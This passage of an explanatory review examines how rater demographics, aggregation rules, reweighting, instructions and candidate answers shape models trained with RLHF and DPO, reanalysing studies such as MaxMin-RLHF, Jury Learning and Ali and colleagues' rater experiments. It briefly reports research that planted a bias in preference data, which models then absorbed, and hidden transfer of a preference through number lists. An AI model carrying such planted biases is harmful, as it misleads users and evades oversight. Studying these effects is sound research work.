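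The researchers constructed these as worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction users of real chatbots lose. But they are relevant to who should be in the pool. Comparisons leave out how strongly raters feel, and over-recruiting a minority that cares a great deal could make up for that. Low-income students, for example, might deserve more than 20% of the say on Pell Grants. The comparisons can't identify which minorities feel this strongly, though, so someone has to decide on other grounds. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

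A voting rule can also reward strategic answers. In the colour example, if two of the three people in the blue camp falsely claim to prefer green to red, blue wins. Raters who don't know how a company combines their judgements would struggle to do this, but a group of users rating a public chatbot might try.

### Rules that treat groups separately

All the rules so far pool everyone's judgements. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, trained a single reward model on the mixture and checked how well it predicted each group's choices.

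| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss of accuracy came when the ratio between the groups changed from equal to two to one. At that ratio, the reward model was already slightly less accurate for the minority than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Real demographic groups overlap far more than these two simulated ones, so pooling their judgements should do less harm.

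Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. With two simulated groups, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, without any demographic information. The method then uses reinforcement learning to try to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. On one dataset, the resulting model beat the untuned model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The figures for a model trained on a ten-to-one mixture were 55.1% and 45.1%.

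Under this rule, the groups' shares of the pool no longer matter, as long as there are enough raters to estimate each group's preferences. Raising group A's share from 60% to 80% would change nothing. Some people will see this as protecting minorities, and others as giving 2% of raters as much power as the other 98%. Somebody also has to choose the number of groups, and each rater has to judge several pairs so that the procedure can assign them to a group.

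A deeper problem is that comparisons don't determine which group is worse off. In the worked example, if each group's scores are centred on zero, helping the worse-off group means giving X half the time. Adding one point to all of A's scores changes none of A's predicted choices, because those depend only on differences between scores. But it makes B the worse-off group whatever the model does, and training with β = 0.1 would then give B's favourite, Y, 88% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores avoids this kind of ambiguity.

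Finding that average is also difficult, because it requires some information about which ratings came from the same person or kind of person. If one rater of every type judges each pair, a DPO-style method can reliably find the right answer, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. That is about half the pairs with groups A and B, and would be about 6% with five evenly divided types. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can use the rest.

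*Jury learning* lets the person who deploys the system choose the mix of raters. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score any comment, using 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, with five ratings per comment. A user then specifies a jury of twelve, such as six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

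The researchers asked content moderators on Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times that in the original rater pool, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, a jury's verdict of toxic or non-toxic differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These comments were more divisive than the rest.

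The new mix of people probably doesn't account for the whole 13.6%, because the standard classifier was also a different model. The jury model was more accurate even at predicting the average score of the people who had actually rated a comment. Its typical error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the moderators' juries had matched the original pool exactly. To isolate the effect of composition, the researchers would have to compare two juries within the same model.

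Modelling individual raters improved predictions more than modelling their groups. The typical error in predicting one person's score was 0.90 for the standard classifier, 0.81 for a model that used the rater's group memberships, and 0.61 for one that also used the rater's identity. This approach requires a database that links each rater's opinions to named traits, perhaps including sexual orientation, and someone could leak or steal it.

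Another option is to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that learns from one comparison per person and adapts its output to the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best single mix for it would have provided (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% (1.28) under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix.

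The method requires knowing each user's group whenever the model answers, and the amount of data it needs depends largely on the size of the smallest group. If that group's share of the pool halves, the developer needs about twice as many raters for the same precision. A chatbot that tells older people one thing about immigration and younger people another may please both, but a company might reasonably want a single answer on matters of truth or safety.

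A less drastic approach trains a single model to reproduce the raters' split. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule that ties the probability of each answer to the share of people who like it best. If it worked perfectly, raising A's share from 60% to 80% would move the model from 51% to 53%, with no magnification. With more than two answers, comparisons alone don't reveal these shares exactly, so the method uses a range of possible values. Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty term for the same purpose. Their first version sometimes produced ungrammatical text or kept repeating one word, so they restricted it to answers to which the fine-tuned model already gave high probability.

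Developers who don't know which groups matter can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. When they mixed ratings collected under two instructions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, the estimated share of variation due to hidden context was larger than for either set alone. Developers can use such a model to flag contested answers without demographic data, but not to determine whether the cause is the raters' backgrounds, their instructions or something else.

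### Reweighting the raters a company already has

If a company keeps individual ratings and knows who gave them, it can often change the effective mix without hiring anyone. It multiplies each rating by:

weight = target share of the rater's group / actual share of the rater's group

A company can make the pool with 60% group A and 40% group B imitate one with 80% A by giving each A rating a weight of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 and each B rating a weight of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The weighted share preferring X is then 53%, and the model from the worked example gives X 77% of the time, as it would if the company had recruited new raters to reach 80% A. This works if the raters already in each group resemble the ones the company would have recruited, and if there are enough of them.

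Reweighting becomes unreliable when a group is small. If a group makes up 20 of 1,000 raters and the company gives it 20% of the influence, each member counts about twelve times as much as any other rater. If each member judges a pair once, the estimate of the group's preference will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Because the group has 20% of the weight, this adds an error of about 2.2 points to the overall result, slightly more than the two-point shift that took the model from 60% to 77%. With 200 raters from the group, the added error would be 0.7 points.

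Collecting more ratings from the same 20 people wouldn't solve this, as the reanalysis of POPQUORN showed. Reweighting would also magnify anything unusual about them, and older people who do online rating work may be unlike most people their age.

If a group is absent from the pool, its actual share is zero and its weight is undefined. Reweighting the other raters cannot reveal what the missing people think. The same applies to combinations of traits, which are much more likely to be missing than single traits. Gordon and colleagues' system does not fill a jury seat from a group with too few people in the data, so they had to drop about 4% of the juror descriptions that moderators requested in their study.

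When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, recruiting new raters can also bring in new topics. Reweighting can't do this because it only changes how much influence existing conversations have.

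## What models do when trained on one group's ratings

Differences between groups that remain after ratings are aggregated matter only if training on them changes the model. DPO can pick up a preference that raters share. In *BA-DPO* (2026), researchers signed answers with names, planted a bias between groups of names in the preference data, and found that every model they tested learned the bias through DPO. DPO also picked up real raters' preferences about length and formatting.

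But researchers can make a planted bias as consistent as they like. Women, conservatives and Germans all disagree a good deal among themselves, so researchers have to train models on these groups' actual ratings to see what the models learn.

### Seven models and three contrasts

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers, drawn at random from a set of 1,761, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" A small model without safety training generated the answers, and was sometimes instructed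 to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

According to the abstract, men rated these answers 18% less toxic than women did. That figure is a difference in odds, so the gap in percentage points is smaller. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. If 50% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. If 50% of White raters agreed, about 59% of Black raters would.

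These gaps are small but probably not all due to chance. The analysis gave each rater a personal baseline, the correction that eliminated the demographic effects in POPQUORN. Of the 70 demographic effects it estimated, seven passed the usual significance threshold, where three or four would be expected by chance.

The researchers then compared female with male raters on toxicity, and liberal with conservative raters and White with Black raters on emotional awareness. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and gave a yes or no for emotional awareness.

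Averaged over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores .049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, or about five more answers in 100 that the judge classified as emotionally aware. Training on White raters' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores .046 higher than training on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores .035 lower than training on men's. None of the three comparisons showed a significant difference on the other measure. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were not clearly more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

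Changing the makeup of the rater pool can therefore change a model, at least when the makeup changes completely. In this experiment, the models changed mostly in manner. The experiment didn't measure their stances on contested questions, and an answer can be rude or considerate whether it defends open borders or closed ones.

### Composition beside technical choices

In three further experiments, the researchers kept the pool of raters mixed and compared different rating scales, aggregation rules, and training methods. The training methods were DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training rewards those that score above the group's average.

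The table shows toxicity and emotional-awareness scores separately because they are in different units. The figures for technical choices are differences between the average effects that Ali and colleagues report. A dash means they did not report that comparison.

| Contrast | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Female or male raters | .035 | Not significant |
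| Liberal or conservative raters | – | .049 |
| White or Black raters | – | .046 |
| Five-point or binary scale | .044 | – |
| All ratings or majority vote | .084 | – |
| All ratings or unanimous labels only | .203 | – |
| DPO or GRPO | .139 | .055 |

On toxicity, keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote made 2.4 times as much difference as replacing male raters with female raters, and the choice between DPO and GRPO made four times as much. The rating scale made about the same difference as gender. On emotional awareness, the choice between DPO and GRPO made about as much difference as the choice between liberal and conservative raters, so technique did not always matter more than who the raters were.

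Rater composition also looks more important when compared with the total effect of training on the ratings. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only .083, and the political contrast is more than half that size. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by .242, and the gender contrast is about a seventh of that.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals, calculated from the reported p-values, run from about .01 to .09 for the political contrast and from about .01 to .06 for the gender contrast.

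The researchers' small, uncensored models could become much less toxic, and two of the seven scored no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. A commercial chatbot that is already polite would probably show a smaller change in toxicity, whoever rated its responses.

### Were the technical comparisons fair?

Some of the technical contrasts may partly reflect how much data each method had. Keeping all ratings gave the researchers 5,475 for toxicity, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 answers. According to the supplement, the unanimous set was smaller still. Its size isn't given, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so it can't have contained many more than 260. Training on unanimous labels reduced toxicity by just .039, and this poor result may be due more to the shortage of data than to consensus.

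The number of labels doesn't fully explain the difference, because averaging, like the majority vote, leaves one label per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging lowered toxicity by .229, compared with .242 for all ratings and .158 for the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is a useful signal that developers should preserve. Their figures support a narrower claim, because an average doesn't record who disagreed or by how much, and averaging reduced toxicity by only .013 less than keeping all ratings.

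Majority voting was at a disadvantage in this experiment because each answer had only about three raters, who chose among five possible ratings. All three would often choose differently, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was often just one person's rating. That probably explains why majority voting did little better than using a single rater's score throughout, which lowered toxicity by .146. With ten raters per item, or with yes-or-no labels, the penalty for majority voting should be smaller than the .084 here.

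The comparison of scales has a similar flaw. The researchers made the binary ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the binary version also had less data.

The researchers used datasets of the same size for DPO and GRPO. The result fits what Bhatia and colleagues saw on immigration, where reinforcement learning shifted a model much less than DPO did on the same pairs. But changing GRPO's settings, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, might have narrowed the gap.

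### Different values or stricter scoring?

In all three group comparisons, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. Men rated the original answers as less toxic, but models trained on their ratings were more toxic. Conservatives and Black raters rated the answers as more emotionally aware, but models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. The groups may have disagreed about which answers were better, or some groups may have rated all the answers more favorably.

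Leniency alone shouldn't affect DPO much, because DPO uses only which of two answers is rated higher. If everyone in a group adds half a point to every score, the order stays the same. But the scale stops at 5. If a strict group rates two answers 4 and 5, a group that is one point more lenient has to rate both 5, and the tie gives no information about which answer is better. Lenient raters could therefore supply weaker training data, and models trained on their ratings would move in the same direction as other models but not as far.

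The study's toxicity results allow a rough check on whether lenient ratings merely weakened the training. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised awareness by .083 and lowered toxicity by about .146. If Black raters' leniency had only weakened the training, models trained on their ratings should also have been more toxic than those trained on White raters' scores, by around .08. For conservatives, the expected difference is about .09. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity in either case (p = .88 and p = .50). This calculation makes the strong assumption that the two scores change in proportion, but the result favours the view that these groups disagreed about which answers were emotionally aware.

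The same check doesn't work for gender, because if men's ratings were just a weaker version of women's, the expected difference in emotional awareness would be about .01, too small to detect. Men agreed with each other about toxicity as much as women did (.38 for both, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so noisier ratings from men are an unlikely cause. Leniency is still a possible cause. To rule it out, the researchers could have subtracted each group's average from its ratings and dropped the pairs on which either group tied, so that both groups' models were trained on the same comparisons.

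### Whose ratings, and whose standard?

A more basic worry is that the contrasts may reflect the particular people who took part rather than their groups. The sample's 138 Black raters could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and all seven models in that contrast learned from the same ratings. The small p-value shows that the seven models responded similarly to these ratings, but it can't show that another 138 Black raters would have produced the same result.

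The design doesn't include a control for chance differences between groups of raters. The study could have split the White raters into two random halves, trained models on each half, and compared the results. If two random halves often differ by .04, a difference of .046 between White and Black raters means little.

The groups also overlap because every rater has a gender, an ethnicity, a political leaning and a country, so the three contrasts aren't independent pieces of evidence. At least 178 of the 748 White raters must have lived in Germany, because the sample included too few Americans to account for them all. If most of the Black raters lived in the United States, as seems likely, the contrast between White and Black raters is partly a contrast between countries. The analysis of ratings adjusted for such overlaps, but balancing the number of ratings before training doesn't correct for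 them.

A company that plans to recruit more Black raters in the same way needs to know the whole difference, because it will also get whatever else distinguishes those raters from its others. Showing that ethnicity itself caused the change requires groups that are alike in country, politics and age. The separate effects of ethnicity and politics also can't simply be added together to predict the effect of training on Black conservatives' ratings.

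The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another possible source of error. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time. Random mistakes would mostly average out over many answers, but a consistent slant wouldn't, and other research gives some reason to suspect one. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' judgements in content moderation with those of different demographic groups. In tests based on three datasets, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On another dataset, the closest group varied by model.

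If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as White liberals do, it will give higher scores to models trained on White or liberal ratings for that reason. A lower score for the models trained on Black raters' judgements might then mean only that those models suit Black users in ways its scores don't capture. The remedy is to bring the raters back and have each group judge all the trained models. Until someone does that, the scores are good evidence that the models differ but poor evidence that one is better, so they don't justify recruiting only White liberals.

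### What a realistic change in the pool would do

Each model in these comparisons learned from one group's ratings alone, but no company is likely to replace an all-male rater pool with an all-female one. If a group's effect is proportional to its share of the pool, as it is in an average of ratings, the expected change in the model is the difference between the one-group models multiplied by the change in share.

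Shifting 20% of the rater pool from conservatives to liberals would raise emotional awareness by 0.2 × .049, or about .01, which is one more answer in 100. Shifting 20% from men to women would lower toxicity by .007.

In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, women made up 57% of the men and women who responded. Moving from that mix to an even split would raise toxicity by about .0025 on the scale from 0 to 1. About 8% of respondents were Black. If that share doubled, with Black raters replacing White ones, GPT-4o-mini would classify about four fewer answers in 1,000 as emotionally aware.

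The effect of changing the mix of raters needn't be proportional to the size of the change. Training can magnify a small majority, so a change has more effect when ratings are almost evenly split than elsewhere. But as long as more ratings from one group always push the model the same way, a partial change can't have more effect than replacing one group's ratings entirely with the other's. The estimated maximum effect on this material is therefore about .05 for emotional awareness and .035 for toxicity.

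A developer can switch from majority votes to averages or full ratings overnight. Even if that switch has only half the .084 effect found in the experiment, its effect is about six times that of shifting a fifth of the rater pool from men to women. The groups may be much further apart on other topics, so these figures shouldn't be applied to abortion, for example.

### Simulated villagers

Companies usually pool everyone's ratings. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün used simulated people to study whose tastes the resulting model moves closer to. They created 5,000 "villagers" with personality traits, and with ages, education levels and incomes that followed American census data. Each villager expressed preferences between responses to ten everyday problems with money, work or relationships. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on all 50,000 resulting pairs with DPO, then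 measured how much closer its responses came to what each villager preferred.

The paper reports that more educated villagers gained more and calls this a source of inequality. Each step of education added .0008 to the gain, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50,000 simulated judgements, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Responses about relationships improved by .075 less than responses about money and work, a difference about 90 times as large as the effect of one step of education. Age and income had no significant effect.

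Llama-3 also generated material for the experiment, underwent the training and judged the results. Berber and Oğuztüzün found the same pattern for education when they varied the judge's prompts. But the experiment involved no people, so while it may show how Llama-3 portrays people with degrees, it can't show what educated people prefer or that real rating data favours them.

### Neutral conversations from four countries

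A stronger claim about rater composition is that raters' opinions influence a model even when they rate something unrelated to those opinions. For example, a rater in Chile might choose between two recipes, and the model might move closer to Chilean opinion on religion. This is somewhat plausible because earlier experiments showed that one model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers alone.

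Researchers tested the idea with PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of live conversations, using only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversy. They took about 600 preference pairs each for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, and trained a separate copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on each country's pairs. They then compared the models' answers to up to 2,556 international opinion-poll questions with the answers of people in the four countries, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

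Training a model on a country's ratings did not reliably bring it closer to that country's opinion. All four models matched American and British opinion at about .74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at .70 to .72. The American model matched its own country .022 better than it matched the other three on average, and the Chilean model matched its own .033 worse, mostly because every model was closer to American and British opinion. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

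The ratings did have a small effect on writing style. The American and British models differed reliably on three of the 22 features compared, though about one such difference would be expected by chance. The American model used more colons and slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one asked more questions. A program that used the 22 features to tell the two models apart was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

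This is weak evidence against hidden transfer in general. Six hundred pairs is very little data, and the researchers accepted pairs in which the participant's two scores differed by as little as two points on PRISM's 100-point scale. A gap that small may not reflect a real preference. A larger model trained on far more ratings might behave differently. Still, the result is consistent with the preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, where the preferred and rejected answers took much the same stance.

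Preference data can shift a model's values when it contains those values. In another project, researchers turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples. Training on these brought models closer to the target countries' answers, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of strong alternatives. In a blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. These examples state a country's views far more directly than ordinary chatbot ratings do.

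### Training on what a group writes

Developers can also skip ratings and fine-tune a model on text that a group's members wrote. OpinionGPT is a set of such models, made by training separate add-ons to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where members of a particular group answer questions.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to the OpinionGPT versions for ten groups, including women, conservatives and Latin Americans. They drew 500 answers per question from each version. For all ten groups, OpinionGPT's spread of answers was closer to that of real members than the ordinary model's was. For eight of the ten, it was also closer than the spread the ordinary model produced when told to answer as a member of the group.

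This result could come from a change in how varied the answers were, rather than from the model taking on the values of whoever wrote its training text. The ordinary model gave less varied answers than people do, and OpinionGPT gave more varied ones, so training on almost any group's posts might bring the answers closer to those of almost any group. Comparing each version with the ordinary model can't rule this out. A better test would check whether the German version matches Germans more closely than the American version does.

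Williams and colleagues also tested whether opinions go together in the simulated groups as they do in the real ones. For example, if the groups that value family most also tend to respect authority most, the simulated groups should show the same link. The researchers calculated the links between all pairs of questions with ordered answers, then correlated the simulated pattern with the real one. Two random halves of the human respondents matched almost perfectly, at .999. OpinionGPT scored .090 and the ordinary model with instructions scored .158, where 0 means no resemblance. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, OpinionGPT's score fell to about zero.

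OpinionGPT gave more lifelike answers to single questions but did not reproduce how the groups differ across questions. The test covered only ten groups and one small model. A company that used this method to give its chatbot a conservative outlook might get some conservative answers without the outlook that connects them.

### Training on national averages

In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) examined how training a model on a country's views affects the answers it gives as members of different groups within that country. They fine-tuned six open models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, on German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey. The training examples paired each question, or a paraphrase of it, with an answer derived from the country's responses as a whole. The researchers then asked the models four other questions, about happiness, politics,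 religious attendance and trust, and had them answer as people of a given country, age, sex, education, job status and marital status.

Their measure, the Population Fidelity Score, combines three scores between 0 and 1:

fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers. Adaptability measures whether the model's answers differ between groups as much as the real ones do. Structure measures whether the model's answers are similar or different for the right groups. The formula multiplies the three, so a model that gives every group the national average scores zero, however accurate it is.

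A model can score well on accuracy without distinguishing between groups. Median accuracy was .83 across 164 combinations of model, question and way of answering, but predicting the overall average for every group was at least as accurate in 157 of them. The median for structure was only .06. The models mostly approximated people's answers overall but captured little of how those answers differed between groups.

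Fine-tuning lowered the fidelity score on average, by .024 after German training and by .014 after Mexican training. Within smaller groups, such as women or retired people, German training improved the score in 42.5% of comparisons and Mexican training in 40.8%. For each target country as a whole, the score rose in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Results varied a lot between models. For German answers about happiness, the largest Gemma model's score rose by .371, while one Qwen model's score fell slightly.

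Training could bring models closer to a country's average without improving how well they simulated groups within it. When the models wrote out full answers, Mexican training moved them .037 closer to the Mexican average but left the fidelity score for Mexico practically unchanged. German training moved them .087 further from the German average. In both target countries, the differences between simulated groups also typically became less realistic in size, whether too large or too small, and the median adaptability score fell from .75 to .50 in Germany and from .62 to .42 in Mexico.

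This is unsurprising because the training examples gave one national answer to each question, with no information about how young and old Germans differ. The same problem would arise if a company recruited raters in Mexico and then combined their judgements into one label per item. The model could at best learn a Mexican average, and Mexicans whose views are far from that average would gain little.

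Da Silva and colleagues trained models on survey answers, though, and tested how well they imitate people whose traits the prompt describes. A model can be bad at imitating a retired Mexican widow and still have learned Mexican raters' views about what a good answer is. The experiment by Ali and colleagues is still the closest of these to how companies use ratings, but no one has yet repeated it with new raters and with questions on which people hold opposing views.

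## How the options, instructions, screening and pay shape ratings

Ali and colleagues swapped one group of raters for another but kept the instructions and the kind of answers the same. A company that collects preference data also decides which answers raters compare, what to ask them to look for, whose ratings to keep and how to pay them. Each decision can shrink or enlarge the effect of the raters' demographic makeup.

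### What raters can choose between

A rater can only reward a value that one of the answers expresses. For example, if the prompt is "I'm struggling with a loss" and all the answers are secular, a devout rater cannot favour a religious one.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

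Each person read 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three answers, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both dimensions. The models' English answers were almost entirely at the secular, self-expressive end, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

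That 41% probably overstates the mismatch. The researchers excluded choices of the ordinary Llama answer, which made up 61% of Americans' choices and 35% of Indians'. Including them moved people's scores towards self-expression, though the scores stayed balanced between traditional and secular. The scoring also treated people and models differently. People could score in the middle by picking the balanced answer, but GPT-4o, which scored the models, almost always had to label an answer as leaning one way or the other, so a slight lean counted as much as a strong one.

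The spread of values looked much the same in all five countries. A company that recruited in India instead of France would probably not get very different values on prompts like these, though it might on prompts about religion or abortion.

Developers usually produce candidate answers by drawing several independently from a model. When Zhang and colleagues drew four this way, at least one leaned traditional in only 15% of sets, averaged across models. Even a pool of raters made up entirely of traditionalists could therefore pick a traditional answer in at most 15% of sets. Asking a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The share of sets with at least one answer that leaned toward survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

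The researchers then tested whether a model could learn values from each kind of set, using prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o replaced the raters and always chose according to one value, which made the simulated pool as close to unanimous as possible. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after fine-tuning and DPO, gave answers that expressed that value more than the original model's answers did. A result of 50% means that training changed nothing.

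| Value that the judge preferred | Answers drawn from one model | Answers drawn from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Raters who wanted only traditional values did not make the model any more traditional when the answers they rated were ordinary ones from a single model. Using answers from 21 models made it slightly more traditional, and using answers from one model with a different prompt had a much larger effect. The answers in the two popular preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined also lacked variety.

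GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect its own criteria for "traditional". Checked against 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was 86% accurate on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Human raters would also disagree with one another and consider other things, such as length, so a real pool of them should shift a model less.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The procedure can also change who takes part, as their recruiting showed. Raters had to follow instructions in English, whatever language they rated in. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian raters were men. They ran a second round of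 recruiting and selected balanced subsets to correct for such gaps, but could not balance education.

### The rater's own view or a rulebook

Two raters with different values may still give the same rating if the instructions leave no room for their values. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, introduced the distinction between *descriptive* and *prescriptive* instructions. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own view, and disagreement is information. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply rules someone else wrote, and disagreement suggests that a rater made a mistake or that the rules are unclear. Community Alignment used descriptive instructions, which told raters to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content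 policy needs prescriptive instructions.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the last column, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Pairs of raters who agreed | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
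| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rulebook | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group.

Any gap between demographic groups has to fit inside this disagreement. Suppose a pool consists of two equal groups. The gap is widest on a post that everyone in one group calls hateful and nobody in the other does, and on such a post half of all pairs of raters disagree. Each percentage point of disagreement between pairs therefore leaves room for at most two points of average gap between the groups:

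- own view: 2 × 26.1 = about 52 points at most
- rulebook: 2 × 6.3 = about 13 points at most

Actual gaps between groups should be well below both maximums, because people also disagree within their own group. But with the rulebook, the largest possible gap is only about a quarter as large.

A strict enough rule leaves no room for raters' backgrounds to affect their ratings. If the instructions tell raters to prefer whichever answer on immigration lists arguments from both sides, a rater who wants open borders and one who wants closed borders can both identify that answer. As long as both follow the rule, raising one group's share of raters from 60% to 80% doesn't change the ratings. The model still learns to be even-handed, but that value comes from whoever wrote the rule. Any effect of demographics then has to come from the rule writers' backgrounds, and there is much less evidence on developers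 than on raters.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rulebook means choosing one belief to encode, and that this can leave out minority beliefs if the people who hold them take no part. But outsiders can read and dispute a written rule if the company publishes it. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators reached the press through a whistleblower. Raters use their own judgement where the rules have gaps, so the researchers recommend a diverse pool even when there is a rulebook.

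The experiment measured overall agreement, so it can't show whether a rulebook shrinks the gaps between demographic groups in the same proportion. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of instructions to raters from several groups and then train models on the results. None of the studies described here does that. The nearest is the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which group gaps narrowed when the question was about harm to others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, ends with a call for experiments on how instructions affect raters' judgements, which suggests that there are still few. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

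### Evidence or authority

Whether a rulebook should override raters depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the first, *extension*, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. OpenAI's InstructGPT team described its work this way, as aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. If that is the aim, the raters don't need to be representative, as long as they choose what the developers would have chosen.

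In the second, raters supply *evidence* about something the developers don't know. Some questions are factual, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, and call for raters with expertise. Others are about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive, and call for raters who resemble that community. Diversity can matter for factual questions too, because people in different situations notice different harms.

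In the third, raters hold *authority*. Their choice counts whether or not it is correct, because they represent the public, much as legislators do. Coyne thinks this role suits political controversies on which reasonable people still disagree. Immigration would be an obvious example. A company that recruits a representative pool for this purpose and then drops the raters who disagree with its staff defeats its own aim. It may also appear to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping control.

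Ordinary raters probably don't have this kind of authority. They don't choose which answers to compare or how the company combines their votes, and the public never agreed to let them decide. Coyne replies that an organisation can delegate a decision and then stay at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. That is possible in principle, but a company isn't at arm's length if it writes the rulebook, generates the options and chooses how to combine the votes.

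Treating raters as expert witnesses is also difficult because experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, attributes experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, not to demographics. A company could therefore recruit clinicians of every age and ethnicity who all share the same clinical philosophy.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

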